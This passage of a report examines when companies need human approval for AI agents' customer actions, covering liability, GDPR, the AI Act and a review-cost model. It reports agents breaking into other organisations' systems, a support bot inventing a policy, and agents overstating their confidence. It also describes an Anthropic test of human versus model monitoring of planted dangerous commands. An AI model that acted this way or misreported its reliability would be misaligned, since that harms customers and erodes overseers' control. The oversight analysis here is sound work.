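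In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled the other way, on different facts. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and had not believed the answer. A customer who asks a company's support agent about its refund policy has much better reason to believe the answer, since the company sets that policy. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is therefore likely to help the subscription company less than it helped OpenAI.

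Lawsuits alone give companies little incentive to prevent errors. Moffatt waited 15 months for C$812.02, and few people would do that over a $40 refund. Customers also can't sue over a label they never see. A regulator can act on behalf of thousands of customers, so its view of who is responsible may matter more to a company than any one customer's claim.

### The FTC chairman's position

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he said he would resist describing agents as autonomous actors with their own desires (The Straits Times, *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct*). He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool, and the people who give the instructions would be liable.

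Ferguson made this remark at a conference, and it does not bind anyone, including the FTC. He was talking about incidents in which AI developers' agents had broken into other organizations' systems, not about refunds. The report takes him to mean the developers who instruct agents. In customer work, the model's developer, the software vendor and the marketer all write instructions, and his remark doesn't settle how they would share the blame.

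Ferguson's record suggests that the company using the agent would carry much of the responsibility. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, recalls that Ferguson opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose writing tool people could use to produce fake reviews. Ferguson argued that the FTC should not punish a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool, and under his leadership the agency withdrew the order. By that logic, a subscription company using an agent would answer for a deceptive email before the model's developer did.

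The comparison with a tool is weakest when an agent chooses its own steps. If a manager tells an agent to resolve billing complaints and it refunds the wrong charge, nobody instructed it to make that refund. But the company gave it the task and access to the payment system. US law on deceptive practices generally doesn't require the FTC to prove that a company meant to deceive. Zweifel-Keegan contrasts this standard with hacking law, where liability can depend on a person's intent.

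Ferguson also said that audit trails had shown agents following the instructions they received. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need tamper-proof logs showing who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits the company enforced. This is his prediction about enforcement, not an FTC requirement.

### What Article 22 covers

Responsibility for an error doesn't tell a company whether it must put a person into the process. The closest thing to a general requirement is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions, and it has two conditions:

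- The decision is based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.
- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

If both conditions hold, the company may automate the decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on health data or other sensitive data. Article 22 therefore often lets a company decide without human review, as long as a person is available afterwards if the customer objects.

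The EU's Court of Justice interpreted both conditions broadly in the SCHUFA judgment of December 7, 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored a woman's ability to repay, and a lender that received the score refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, but it gave her only general information and treated the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

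The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, nobody would be answerable under Article 22, because the agency would say it had not made the decision, and the lender, which had a person involved, could not explain the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the customer doesn't have to object before it applies.

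The subscription company could be in the lender's position if it buys fraud scores from a vendor and closes any account that scores above a set threshold. Under Article 22, the vendor could then be the one making the decision, and it would have no contract with the customer that might justify it. The judgment concerned two separate organizations, but similar reasoning might apply when a company's own model produces a score and its employees almost always follow it.

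### What counts as meaningful human involvement

A company can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone click "approve". Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

Suppose a model flags a customer for refund abuse, and an employee sees only her name, a score of 0.92 and two buttons. The employee may have the authority to reject the flag, but nothing on the screen gives a reason to. If the screen also shows her orders, her messages and the payment log, and the employee has time to read them, the review could qualify as human review. It could still fail if employees approve nearly every case by habit.

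In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their involvement was little more than a symbolic act. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links a later €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

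Legally, human review depends on what the reviewer could do and actually did, not on where the approval step appears in a diagram. A company that wants to rely on its reviewers should record how often they overturn the model's output and how long they spend on each case. A low overturn rate proves little by itself, because the model may be right, but the company can plant errors to test whether reviewers would notice real ones.

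### A newsletter, a price, a refund and a closed account

Most marketing fails the second condition. The table assumes that no employee looks at the decision before it takes effect.

| Automated action | Legal or similarly significant effect | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| **A newsletter goes to customers a model selected** | Hardly ever | No, with rare exceptions |
| **A model sets a personalised price** | Only if the price effectively shuts someone out | Rarely |
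| **An agent refuses a refund** | Arguably, if the company owes the money | Sometimes |
| **An agent closes a customer's account** | Yes, because it ends a contract | Yes |

The 2018 guidelines treat ordinary targeted advertising as outside Article 22. But they warn that an advertisement could have a significant effect if it exploits a weakness, for example when a company keeps offering high-interest loans to someone it knows is in financial trouble. If the subscription company's model finds messages about unpaid bills and the software replies with a loan offer, the campaign would be much harder to defend than a newsletter.

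Other parts of the GDPR still apply to the newsletter. A customer can object at any time to direct marketing and the profiling behind it, and the company must then stop. She can also ask for the data the company holds on her. The label "likely to cancel" is personal data, so an access request is one of the few ways she could discover that it is wrong.

On prices, the guidelines give the example of charges so high that they effectively bar someone from a product. Giving a €15 discount to one customer and not another falls far short of that. But a separate EU consumer rule requires a trader to tell customers before an online purchase if the trader personalised the price by automated decision-making. A retention discount based on a model's label arguably counts as a personalised price, so the discount workflow may need this notice even though it needs no reviewer. The US has no equivalent national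 rule, but The Straits Times reports that the FTC plans to request data from consumer-facing companies on their personalised pricing and has already brought cases over disclosure. Discrimination law may also apply if a segment results in worse prices for people of one ethnic origin, whether or not a person reviews the decision.

Refunds are the hardest of the four. The guidelines count a decision as having legal effects if it affects a person's rights under a contract. If the company charges a customer twice, it owes her the second payment, so an automated refusal to refund it arguably qualifies. The company could reply that she keeps her legal claim whatever its agent says, and that the amount is small. Refusing a goodwill payment, which she has no right to, would seldom qualify. A cautious company can avoid the argument by letting the agent grant refunds on its own but sending every refusal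 to an employee, since a customer is unlikely to contest a refund she asked for.

Closing an account is a much clearer case, because the guidelines list cancelling a contract as an example of a legal effect. The company needs either a reviewer who can really change the outcome or one of the exceptions, with a person available if the customer contests the closure.

### Whether the EU has changed Article 22

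In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement that such decisions are allowed if one of the exceptions applies. It would also let a company rely on contractual necessity even if a person could have made the decision instead.

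EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the amendment would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. But the exceptions would remain, so the new wording on necessity would probably matter more to companies. At present, a customer can argue that automation was not necessary to refuse her refund, since an employee could easily have read her request. The amendment would make that argument much weaker.

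EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that an early compromise draft from the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, dropped the change. A later draft, dated May (Council of the EU, 2026), revived it in a different form. That draft restored the customer's right not to be subject to such decisions, but its explanatory text still let a company automate a decision that a person could also take. Under that text, the company should choose the less intrusive method where several automated methods work equally well.

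The governments agreed their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) and *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (Society for Computers & Law) describe changes on AI training, cookies and incident reports, but neither mentions Article 22, so a company can't safely assume that the May wording survived. Negotiations on a final text can start only once the European Parliament has a position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the Parliament and the Council adopt a final text, the existing Article 22 applies.

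### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems whether or not they make decisions about individuals. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design their systems so that anyone interacting directly with one knows it is AI, unless this is obvious. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A company that launches a support agent called "Sam" may therefore be the provider, even if the underlying model comes from Anthropic or Google.

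Live chat and email conversations with such an agent fall under this duty. A one-way discount email with model-written text is harder to call an interaction. The duty to disclose also doesn't require anyone to check the answer, so Cursor's bot could have been labeled as AI and still given customers a login policy that didn't exist.

The human-oversight duty in Article 14 is much stricter, but it covers only high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. Companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

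Ordinary customer workflows are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Choosing who gets a campaign, answering support requests and granting refunds don't appear there. A few neighbouring uses do:

- Assessing a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, except to detect financial fraud. A subscription company that let a model decide who may pay for a device in instalments could fall into this category.
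- Assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance is high-risk too.
- So is recognizing emotions from biometric data such as a voice. A model that detects anger in a caller's voice would qualify, whereas one that labels an email "negative" would not, because the definition doesn't cover text alone.

The duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026. Lawmakers separated the AI Act amendments from the GDPR ones so that they could extend that deadline before it passed (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). On May 7, the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement that also set fixed dates for the duty to tell people when a high-risk system is used on them (Digital Policy Alert). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses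 listed above.

### California

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making took effect on January 1, 2026, and companies that already used such technology must comply by January 1, 2027. They apply to larger businesses and to those that deal heavily in personal data. The regulations cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, and they define human involvement more precisely than the GDPR does. The person must:

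1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information; and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision.

A reviewer fails this test if they can reject a recommendation but don't understand what the score means, or if they understand the score but never open the customer's record.

The regulations limit these duties to significant decisions, which concern financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Advertising is expressly excluded. The newsletter, the price, the refund and the closed account would therefore not normally count as significant decisions, although an instalment plan counts as a financial service. For significant decisions, a company must notify people beforehand, explain the logic on request and generally let them opt out. In some cases it need not offer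 the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

A separate California disclosure statute prohibits a company from using a bot online to deceive people about the bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something. Unlike Article 50 of the AI Act, it applies only when the company intends to mislead.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced most of it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect on February 5, 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When a company judges whether a person's involvement was meaningful, it must consider how far the decision was based on profiling.

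The UK keeps the threshold of a legal or similarly significant effect, so the four actions above should be classified much as they are in the EU. But a UK company no longer needs one of the three narrow exceptions to automate a significant decision, unless it uses sensitive data such as health information. It must tell the customer about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. An agent may therefore close an account in the UK without prior human approval, provided that the company has someone who can reopen it.

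The UK's consumer law applies to the smaller actions as well. Under March 2026 guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces that law, a business is as responsible for how an AI agent treats customers as for how an employee does, even if another company supplied the agent. An agent that misleads customers about their refund rights can therefore put the business in breach of consumer law, even if no single refusal is significant enough for data protection law. Since April 2025 the authority has been able to fine companies up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover without going to court first.

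## Deciding which actions need approval

Where the law doesn't require a reviewer, the subscription company must decide whether to have one. A reviewer prevents some losses, but also takes time, keeps customers waiting and sometimes blocks a correct action. The company can weigh these effects for each type of action if it can estimate them roughly.

### When a review pays for itself

The comparison needs six estimates:

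- *p*, the chance that the action is wrong
- *L*, the loss if a wrong action runs
- *q*, the catch rate, or the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops
- *c*, the cost of one review, including the delay
- *f*, the chance that the reviewer stops a correct action
- *V*, the value the company loses when that happens

If nobody reviews the action, the average loss is *p* × *L*. If somebody does, the company pays *c* every time, loses *L* whenever the reviewer misses an error, and loses *V* whenever the reviewer stops a correct action. The average loss is then

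*c* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *V*

Review pays when this is less than *p* × *L*, which simplifies to

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *V*

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents, and the right side is what the reviewer costs. The table applies the formula to three invented cases, with *f* = 0.03.

| | Ticket label | €150 refund | Campaign to 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
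| **Chance of error (*p*)** | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| **Loss if wrong (*L*)** | €2 | €150 | €20,000 |
| **Cost of a review (*c*)** | €0.80 | €1.60 | €40 |
| **Value of a correct action (*V*)** | Negligible | €20 | €1,000 |
| **Total cost of reviewing** | €0.80 | €2.18 | €69.10 |
| **Loss prevented if *q* = 0.6** | €0.06 | €3.60 | €360 |
| **Loss prevented if *q* = 0.136** | €0.01 | €0.82 | €81.60 |

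With a catch rate of 60 percent, the refund review prevents an average loss of 0.04 × 0.6 × €150 = €3.60. It costs €1.60 + 0.96 × 0.03 × €20 = €2.18, so the company gains €1.42 per refund. The company gains about €291 from reviewing the campaign. Reviewing ticket labels would lose money, since even a reviewer who caught every error would save €0.10 at a cost of €0.80.

A 60 percent catch rate may be optimistic. At 13.6 percent, a rate the next section explains, the refund review loses money and the campaign review saves only €12.50 more than it costs. The refund review breaks even at a catch rate of about 36 percent, and the campaign review at about 12 percent. A company that doesn't test its reviewers can't tell whether requiring approval for refunds saves money.

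Even with the higher catch rate, the refund review costs more than it saves if the agent's error rate falls below 2.4 percent or the refund is smaller than about €91. Delay can also make the review too expensive. If one waiting customer in ten writes in again and each message costs €5 to answer, waiting adds €0.50 to the cost of every review. The refund review loses money if delay adds more than €1.42.

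Reviewing a random half of the refunds is a poor compromise, because it prevents half the loss at half the cost. If review saves more than it costs, the company should review every refund. Factories apply the same reasoning to incoming parts. Under certain assumptions, the cheapest policy is to inspect everything or nothing, a rule that SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) traces to *Out of the Crisis*, by the quality-control specialist W. Edwards Deming. A small random sample is still useful for measuring *p*, but selective review saves money only if the company can tell risky refunds from safe ones.

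The company can also decide not to run an action. If a correct campaign earns €1,000 and the chance of a €20,000 error rises to 5 percent, the campaign on average earns €950 and loses €1,000 to errors. The company should then fix the segment before deciding who approves the campaign.

### Losses that the estimates miss

Past results are a poor guide to *L* when most of the risk comes from very rare events. In February 2026, the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb meant to give away a total of 620,000 won (less than $500) in prizes. According to Financial News' *Bithumb Sprayed 620,000 'Ghost Coins' with a Single Click* (2026), an input error changed the unit from won to bitcoin. Reuters' *Korean Crypto Exchange Accidentally Gave Away $44 Billion Worth of Bitcoin* (2026) reports that Bithumb restricted the 695 affected accounts within 35 minutes and recovered 99.7 percent of the coins.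 The remaining 0.3 percent was worth about $130 million. Bitcoin Magazine quotes a Bithumb executive's email telling employees that a single error in setting a reward unit could destabilize the whole exchange.

A person made that mistake, but a language-model workflow that pays out rewards could make a similar one. Anyone judging by earlier promotions would have expected a loss of a few hundred dollars at most.

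Suppose the subscription company's campaign also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a €5 million loss. This adds €500 to the average loss, nearly as much as the €600 from ordinary errors. Even after 1,000 campaigns without such a loss, the true risk could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. A firm limit on the total payout is a better defence than a risk estimate that nobody can check.

The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. If an agent wrongly refuses a €150 refund and the customer gives up, the company keeps €150 that it owes her. If the company counts only its own losses, *L* is negative, so reviewing refusals could never save it money. It has to include the customer's loss in *L* to see that a wrong refusal does as much harm as a wrong payment. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of errors in content moderation from the business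 a company loses when customers leave. This measure is practical but omits harm to customers who stay.

Errors that nobody reports make *p* look too low. Most customers give no feedback even when asked. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers rated only 17 percent of customer service chats in a large experiment at Alibaba. If the subscription company learns of only one wrong refund in five, it will put the error rate at 0.8 percent instead of 4. It will then drop the review because it thinks each one prevents a loss of €0.72, when the true figure is €3.60.

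Unreported errors also make reviewers look more accurate than they are. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors will stop 24 of 40 wrong refunds and miss 16. If only three of those 16 are discovered, the company will believe that its reviewer catches nearly 90 percent.

The catch rate can also change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most research on handing decisions to experts treats an expert's reliability as fixed, although fatigue and cognitive biases change it. They propose a system that takes an expert's recent results into account. If the subscription company's employees also have to approve every ticket label, they may tire, and their catch rate on refunds may fall below the 36 percent at which reviewing refunds breaks even.

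### How reach, reversibility and legal effect change the loss

The campaign's €20,000 loss amounts to only €0.40 for each of its 50,000 recipients. Small losses add up across many customers, but the company may overlook this when an agent acts on one customer at a time. Cursor's support bot sent individual emails, yet a model that invents a policy for one customer may repeat it to everyone who asks. If 2,000 customers ask the same question and all get the same wrong answer, a mistake that costs €2 per customer costs €4,000 in total. Reviewing every reply would cost €1,600, while reviewing only the first ten replies on each new topic would cost €8 per topic and could expose the mistake early.

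An action is less dangerous if the company can undo it. Let *H* be the loss if an error stands, *u* the share of errors that the company notices and reverses in time, and *k* the cost of reversing one. Then

*L* = (1 − *u*) × *H* + *u* × *k*

Suppose the company can recover 60 percent of its wrong €150 refunds at a cost of €5 each. *L* falls from €150 to €63, and the review prevents a loss of €1.51, which is less than its cost of €2.18. But *u* includes only errors that someone notices. An employee can correct a wrong label in seconds, but a wrong label that nobody finds does as much damage as a permanent one. The company cannot recall a sent email, although a quick correction may reduce the harm.

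Legal consequences can make a small error expensive. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* explains that under Australian consumer law, a chatbot that denies a shopper a remedy or promises too large a discount can put the retailer in breach. Small pricing errors also create legal exposure if a chatbot makes them often enough. The hardware chain Bunnings had to tighten the safeguards on its assistant after it gave step-by-step instructions for replacing the plug on an extension cord, a job that is illegal for unlicensed people in Queensland. For that error, *L* has to include the chance that someone gets an electric shock as well as the price of the cord.

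Since May 2025, Lloyd's of London has offered insurance that covers court claims by people harmed by an underperforming AI product, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The premium gives a company some idea of its legal risk, but it doesn't reflect harm to customers who never sue. Where the law requires review, the company has to provide it even if the formula shows a loss.

### How sure a model must be to act alone

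So far, every refund has had the same 4 percent chance of being wrong. If the model's confidence showed which refunds were doubtful, the company could review only those.

The basic rule comes from a 1970 paper by Chow. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains it, a classifier may answer or decline. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and *c* for declining. The classifier should answer only if its chance of being right is above 1 − *c*. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the threshold is 80 percent, and the classifier should answer whether its chance of being right is 88 or 96 percent. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version in which the penalty for declining varies from case to case. In customer work it usually does, because a customer in a live chat minds waiting more than one who wrote overnight.

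*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) adapts the rule to agents that can hand a decision to a person. With a separate price for errors, the threshold becomes 1 − *c*/*L*, or 98.9 percent for the €150 refund, assuming that the person always decides correctly. Research on "learning to defer", reviewed in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), drops that assumption and includes the person's own errors as well as the cost of asking. A system should then hand over the cases where the person would do enough better than the model to justify that cost. These are not always the cases where the model is least sure.

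The review formula gives the corresponding threshold for an imperfect reviewer. If *s* is the chance that a particular action is right, then *p* = 1 − *s*, and the action may run alone when

(1 − *s*) × *q* × *L* ≤ *c* + *s* × *f* × *V*

Solving for *s* gives

*s* ≥ (*q* × *L* − *c*) / (*q* × *L* + *f* × *V*)

With a perfect reviewer (*q* = 1 and *f* = 0), this is again 1 − *c*/*L*.

| Confidence needed to act alone | Perfect reviewer | *q* = 0.6 | *q* = 0.136 |
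|---|---|---|---|
| **Ticket label** | 60% | 33% | None |
| **€150 refund** | 98.9% | 97.6% | 89.5% |
| **Campaign to 50,000 people** | 99.8% | 99.4% | 97.5% |

The threshold falls as the reviewer gets worse, because sending a case to a poor reviewer achieves less. A lower threshold does not make the unreviewed cases safer. If 10 percent of a group of refunds are wrong and review won't help, the company may have to improve the agent or take the task away from it.

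The threshold also changes if the second party redoes the work instead of approving or rejecting it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior agent that can pass a task to a more reliable senior one. At the last step, the junior should pass the task on if its confidence is below *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the senior's reliability and *c* is the cost of passing the task on. If the senior is right 95 percent of the time and the refund costs are as above, the threshold is 93.9 percent. A junior that is 97 percent likely to be right should keep the task, because the senior is less likely to be right.

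Asking the customer is sometimes better than either acting without approval or sending the case to a reviewer. Lin and colleagues note that two cases can carry the same risk of failure even though a quick question would resolve one and nothing would help with the other. An agent that doesn't know which of two March charges the customer means can ask her, whereas a reviewer would have to guess from the same message. The agent has to ask before it sends the money.

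*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a blunter rule, under which the agent asks a person if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost is over a limit. In customer work, irreversibility matters mainly when the loss is large. But the guide counts sending emails as irreversible, so a company that followed the rule literally would need an employee to approve every emailed reply, even those about parcel tracking.

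### When the confidence figure is wrong

All these thresholds are right only if the model's confidence is calibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the average cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. Suppose the refund agent overstates its chance of being right by 5 percentage points. It will act alone whenever its true chance is 92.6 percent or more. At 92.6 percent, a review would cost €2.16 and prevent a loss of €6.66, so the company loses about €4.50 each time the agent skips one. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work that found Chow's rule performs badly when the estimated probabilities are far off.

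Language models often misjudge their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models real past cases, such as hotel bookings that guests might cancel and loan applications, and asked them to predict the outcome and then either act on the prediction or hand the decision to a person. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66 percent of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80 percent, close to its actual accuracy of 78 percent, but they were 38 points too low in some conditions and 27 points too high in others.

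The models also differed in how readily they asked for help. When the researchers supplied an accuracy figure, GPT-5-mini tended to act if the figure was above about 53 percent, and GPT-5-nano only if it was above about 91 percent. A company that tells its agent to "ask if unsure" may get a very different number of requests after a model update. Telling GPT-5-mini how serious an error would be and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct decisions about when to ask from 64.7 to 87.1 percent.

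Training a small model to calculate the expected cost worked even better, and the model made almost no mistakes as long as someone supplied the accuracy figure. Without that figure, the model made one up, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and did the arithmetic correctly with the wrong input. When an error cost four times as much as asking, only 48 to 68 percent of its decisions were then right. It is safer for the company to measure the accuracy itself and let ordinary software apply the threshold.

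Coding agents are a more extreme example. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents reviewed finished attempts at 100 difficult programming tasks and estimated the chance that each had succeeded. The average estimate was 73 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex, which had solved 35 percent, and 61 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, which had solved 27 percent. Refunds are much easier than these tasks, and newer models may judge their own work more accurately, so the gap is probably a different size for refunds.

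*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence was consistently too high but still helped to rank cases. A company could therefore have a reviewer check the tenth of refunds the agent is least confident about, even if the scores overstate how often it is right. To set a cutoff based on actual accuracy, the company has to check a sample of cases and work out how often the agent was right at each level of confidence.

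A company with enough labelled cases can train a separate model to choose which outputs people should review. Bachar and colleagues trained a small one to predict when a language model had made a mistake in content moderation. They set the cost of a review at about 64 percent of the cost of an error. With no review, GPT-4o-mini's errors cost $127. Using the best simple confidence measure to choose cases for review cost slightly more, $132, because it sent reviewers 331 cases, many of which were fine. The trained model sent 148 and cut the cost to $38.

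GPT-4o-mini showed the largest gain. For GPT-4o, simple confidence measures alone reduced the cost to $74, and the trained model reduced it to $51. Some models gained nothing on a second set of cases, all videos. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error they see. Training on the text cases took about 3,500 labelled examples, which a small company is unlikely to have. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training an agent on the outcomes of its own tasks can make its confidence a reliable early signal, but a marketer who rents a model through Customer.io can't retrain it.

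### The case for leaving the reviewer out

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 refunds of €150 a day and the reviewers have the lower catch rate. All 1,000 customers wait while the reviewers stop about five of the 40 wrong refunds and about 29 correct ones. Most of the customers who notice the review are worse off because of it. The company spends €1,600 on reviews and loses another €576 on the correct refunds it stopped, to save €816.

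Removing the reviewers also makes the service more consistent, because software can apply one rule to everyone, while two tired employees may treat the same claim differently. The company could then spend the €1,600 a day on better records and testing. If that reduced the error rate from 4 percent to 2, even reviewers who caught 60 percent of errors would no longer be worth their cost.

The Alibaba experiment offers some support from real customers. In August 2024, Wang and colleagues randomly divided 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, into two groups. Workers in one group supervised an AI system that answered standard requests, and they could take over a chat at any time. Workers in the other group answered every request themselves. Chats that the AI finished alone took 64.6 percent less time than comparable chats with a person, and the number of customers who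 came back with the same problem within a week did not change significantly. The supervisors also had more attention for the customers they still served themselves, and those customers gave slightly higher ratings.

The savings can be large. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) cites an ITPro article reporting that, according to Microsoft's chief commercial officer, Judson Althoff, AI saved the company more than $500 million in 2024, mainly in its call centres. Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in reporting large savings, and the figure doesn't show how much of the saving came from removing reviews.

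### Where full automation fails

This argument is right for small, routine actions, as the ticket label example shows. The refund example also supports it if the reviewers are poor. But the Alibaba result covers a narrow range of work. Standard requests made up 5.8 percent of the chats in the experiment, and the AI finished only about a third of those it handled alone.

| How the AI's chats ended | Share | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating (out of 5) |
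|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The AI finished alone** | 35.0% | −64.6% | No significant change | −0.86 |
| **Software called a worker because the problem was too hard for the AI** | 44.1% | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| **A worker stepped in unprompted** | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| **Software called a worker because the customer was frustrated** | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |

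Wang and colleagues compared chats that the AI finished to similar chats that people handled from start to finish. They matched the chats on twelve characteristics, but those that the AI could finish were probably easier in ways the data don't show. Customers also rated the AI's chats much lower. The researchers attribute this to how the AI communicates, since repeat contacts did not rise, but some customers may have given up instead of getting in touch again.

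Workers maintained the quality of service when the problem was technical, but did badly when they took over from the AI after a customer had become frustrated. In those chats they wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions, though some of these customers might have been hard to satisfy anyway. The results are still a reason to bring a person in early rather than leave people out. The workers were watching chats and stepping in, so the results don't show how well an approval step would work.

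Customers may also look for errors they can profit from. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* describes an unverified Reddit post by a British business owner. He wrote that a customer had talked his chatbot into a 25 percent discount, negotiated it up to 80 percent, ordered goods for more than £8,000 and threatened to sue if he cancelled. If the story is true, the owner would have learned little about this risk by measuring the chatbot's error rate on ordinary customers. The chatbot needed a maximum discount, with a person deciding on anything above it.

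From January 1, 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer who is stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call the customer back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A company with customers there therefore can't save money by cutting its support staff entirely, and it has good reason not to keep them busy approving ticket labels.

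### How to treat common actions

Lin and colleagues describe a method in which the company sorts actions into risk tiers beforehand and withholds whole classes of irreversible actions from the agent. The method is coarse, but it doesn't depend on the model's confidence in each case, so it limits the worst harm when the confidence figures are wrong.

Software can take over part of the reviewer's work. *trajectory-judge* (2026) lists what a retailer's refund agent must do. Among other things, the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, confirm eligibility before issuing the refund, and refund exactly the authorised amount. A program can check most of this for less than €1.60 per refund, which leaves reviewers free to handle cases where the policy is unclear.

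The table assumes that no law requires stricter treatment. Its €90 limit for refunds comes from the invented figures, with a catch rate of 60 percent. With a catch rate of 13.6 percent, the limit would be €400. Each company has to calculate its own limit.

| Action | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Marketing** | | |
| Label for use in one workflow | Runs alone | A mistake costs less than a review |
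| Label on the permanent profile | Runs alone; an employee checks a regular sample | Other campaigns may reuse it |
| €15 retention discount | Runs alone within a total budget that a manager approves | Each loss is small, but they add up |
| Campaign to a large segment | A manager approves both the segment and the text | It reaches thousands, and nobody can recall it |
| **Sales** | | |
| Follow-up email to a prospect | Runs alone and stops when the prospect replies | The likely loss is one contact |
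| Discount above the standard limit | A salesperson approves it | Customers may push the agent for more |
| Change to contract terms | A salesperson approves it | It may bind the company for years |
| **Support** | | |
| Sending a request to the right queue | Runs alone | An employee can redirect it |
| Answer about a price or policy | Runs alone if software finds a match in the current records; otherwise an employee answers | The customer may rely on it, and the model may repeat it |
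| Refund up to about €90 | Runs alone after software checks the charge and the amount | A review costs more than it saves |
| Larger refund | An employee approves it | The possible loss justifies a review |
| Refusal of a refund | An employee decides | The customer bears the loss and may not complain |
| Merging or deleting customer records | An employee approves it unless the company can restore them | Nobody may notice until the data are gone |
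| Advice on electrical or other safety matters | The agent passes the customer to a qualified employee | A wrong answer could injure someone |
| Closing an account | An employee decides | It ends a contract |

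## Making human approval catch errors

To find out whether a reviewer is careful, someone has to give the reviewer a wrong request and see whether they reject it. A log full of approvals doesn't show this, since most requests are fine.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic ran such a test on its programming agent, Claude Code, which traditionally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

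Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. An automatic check, in which a language model judges the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also counted the cases in which only one of the two caught the danger, and the other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
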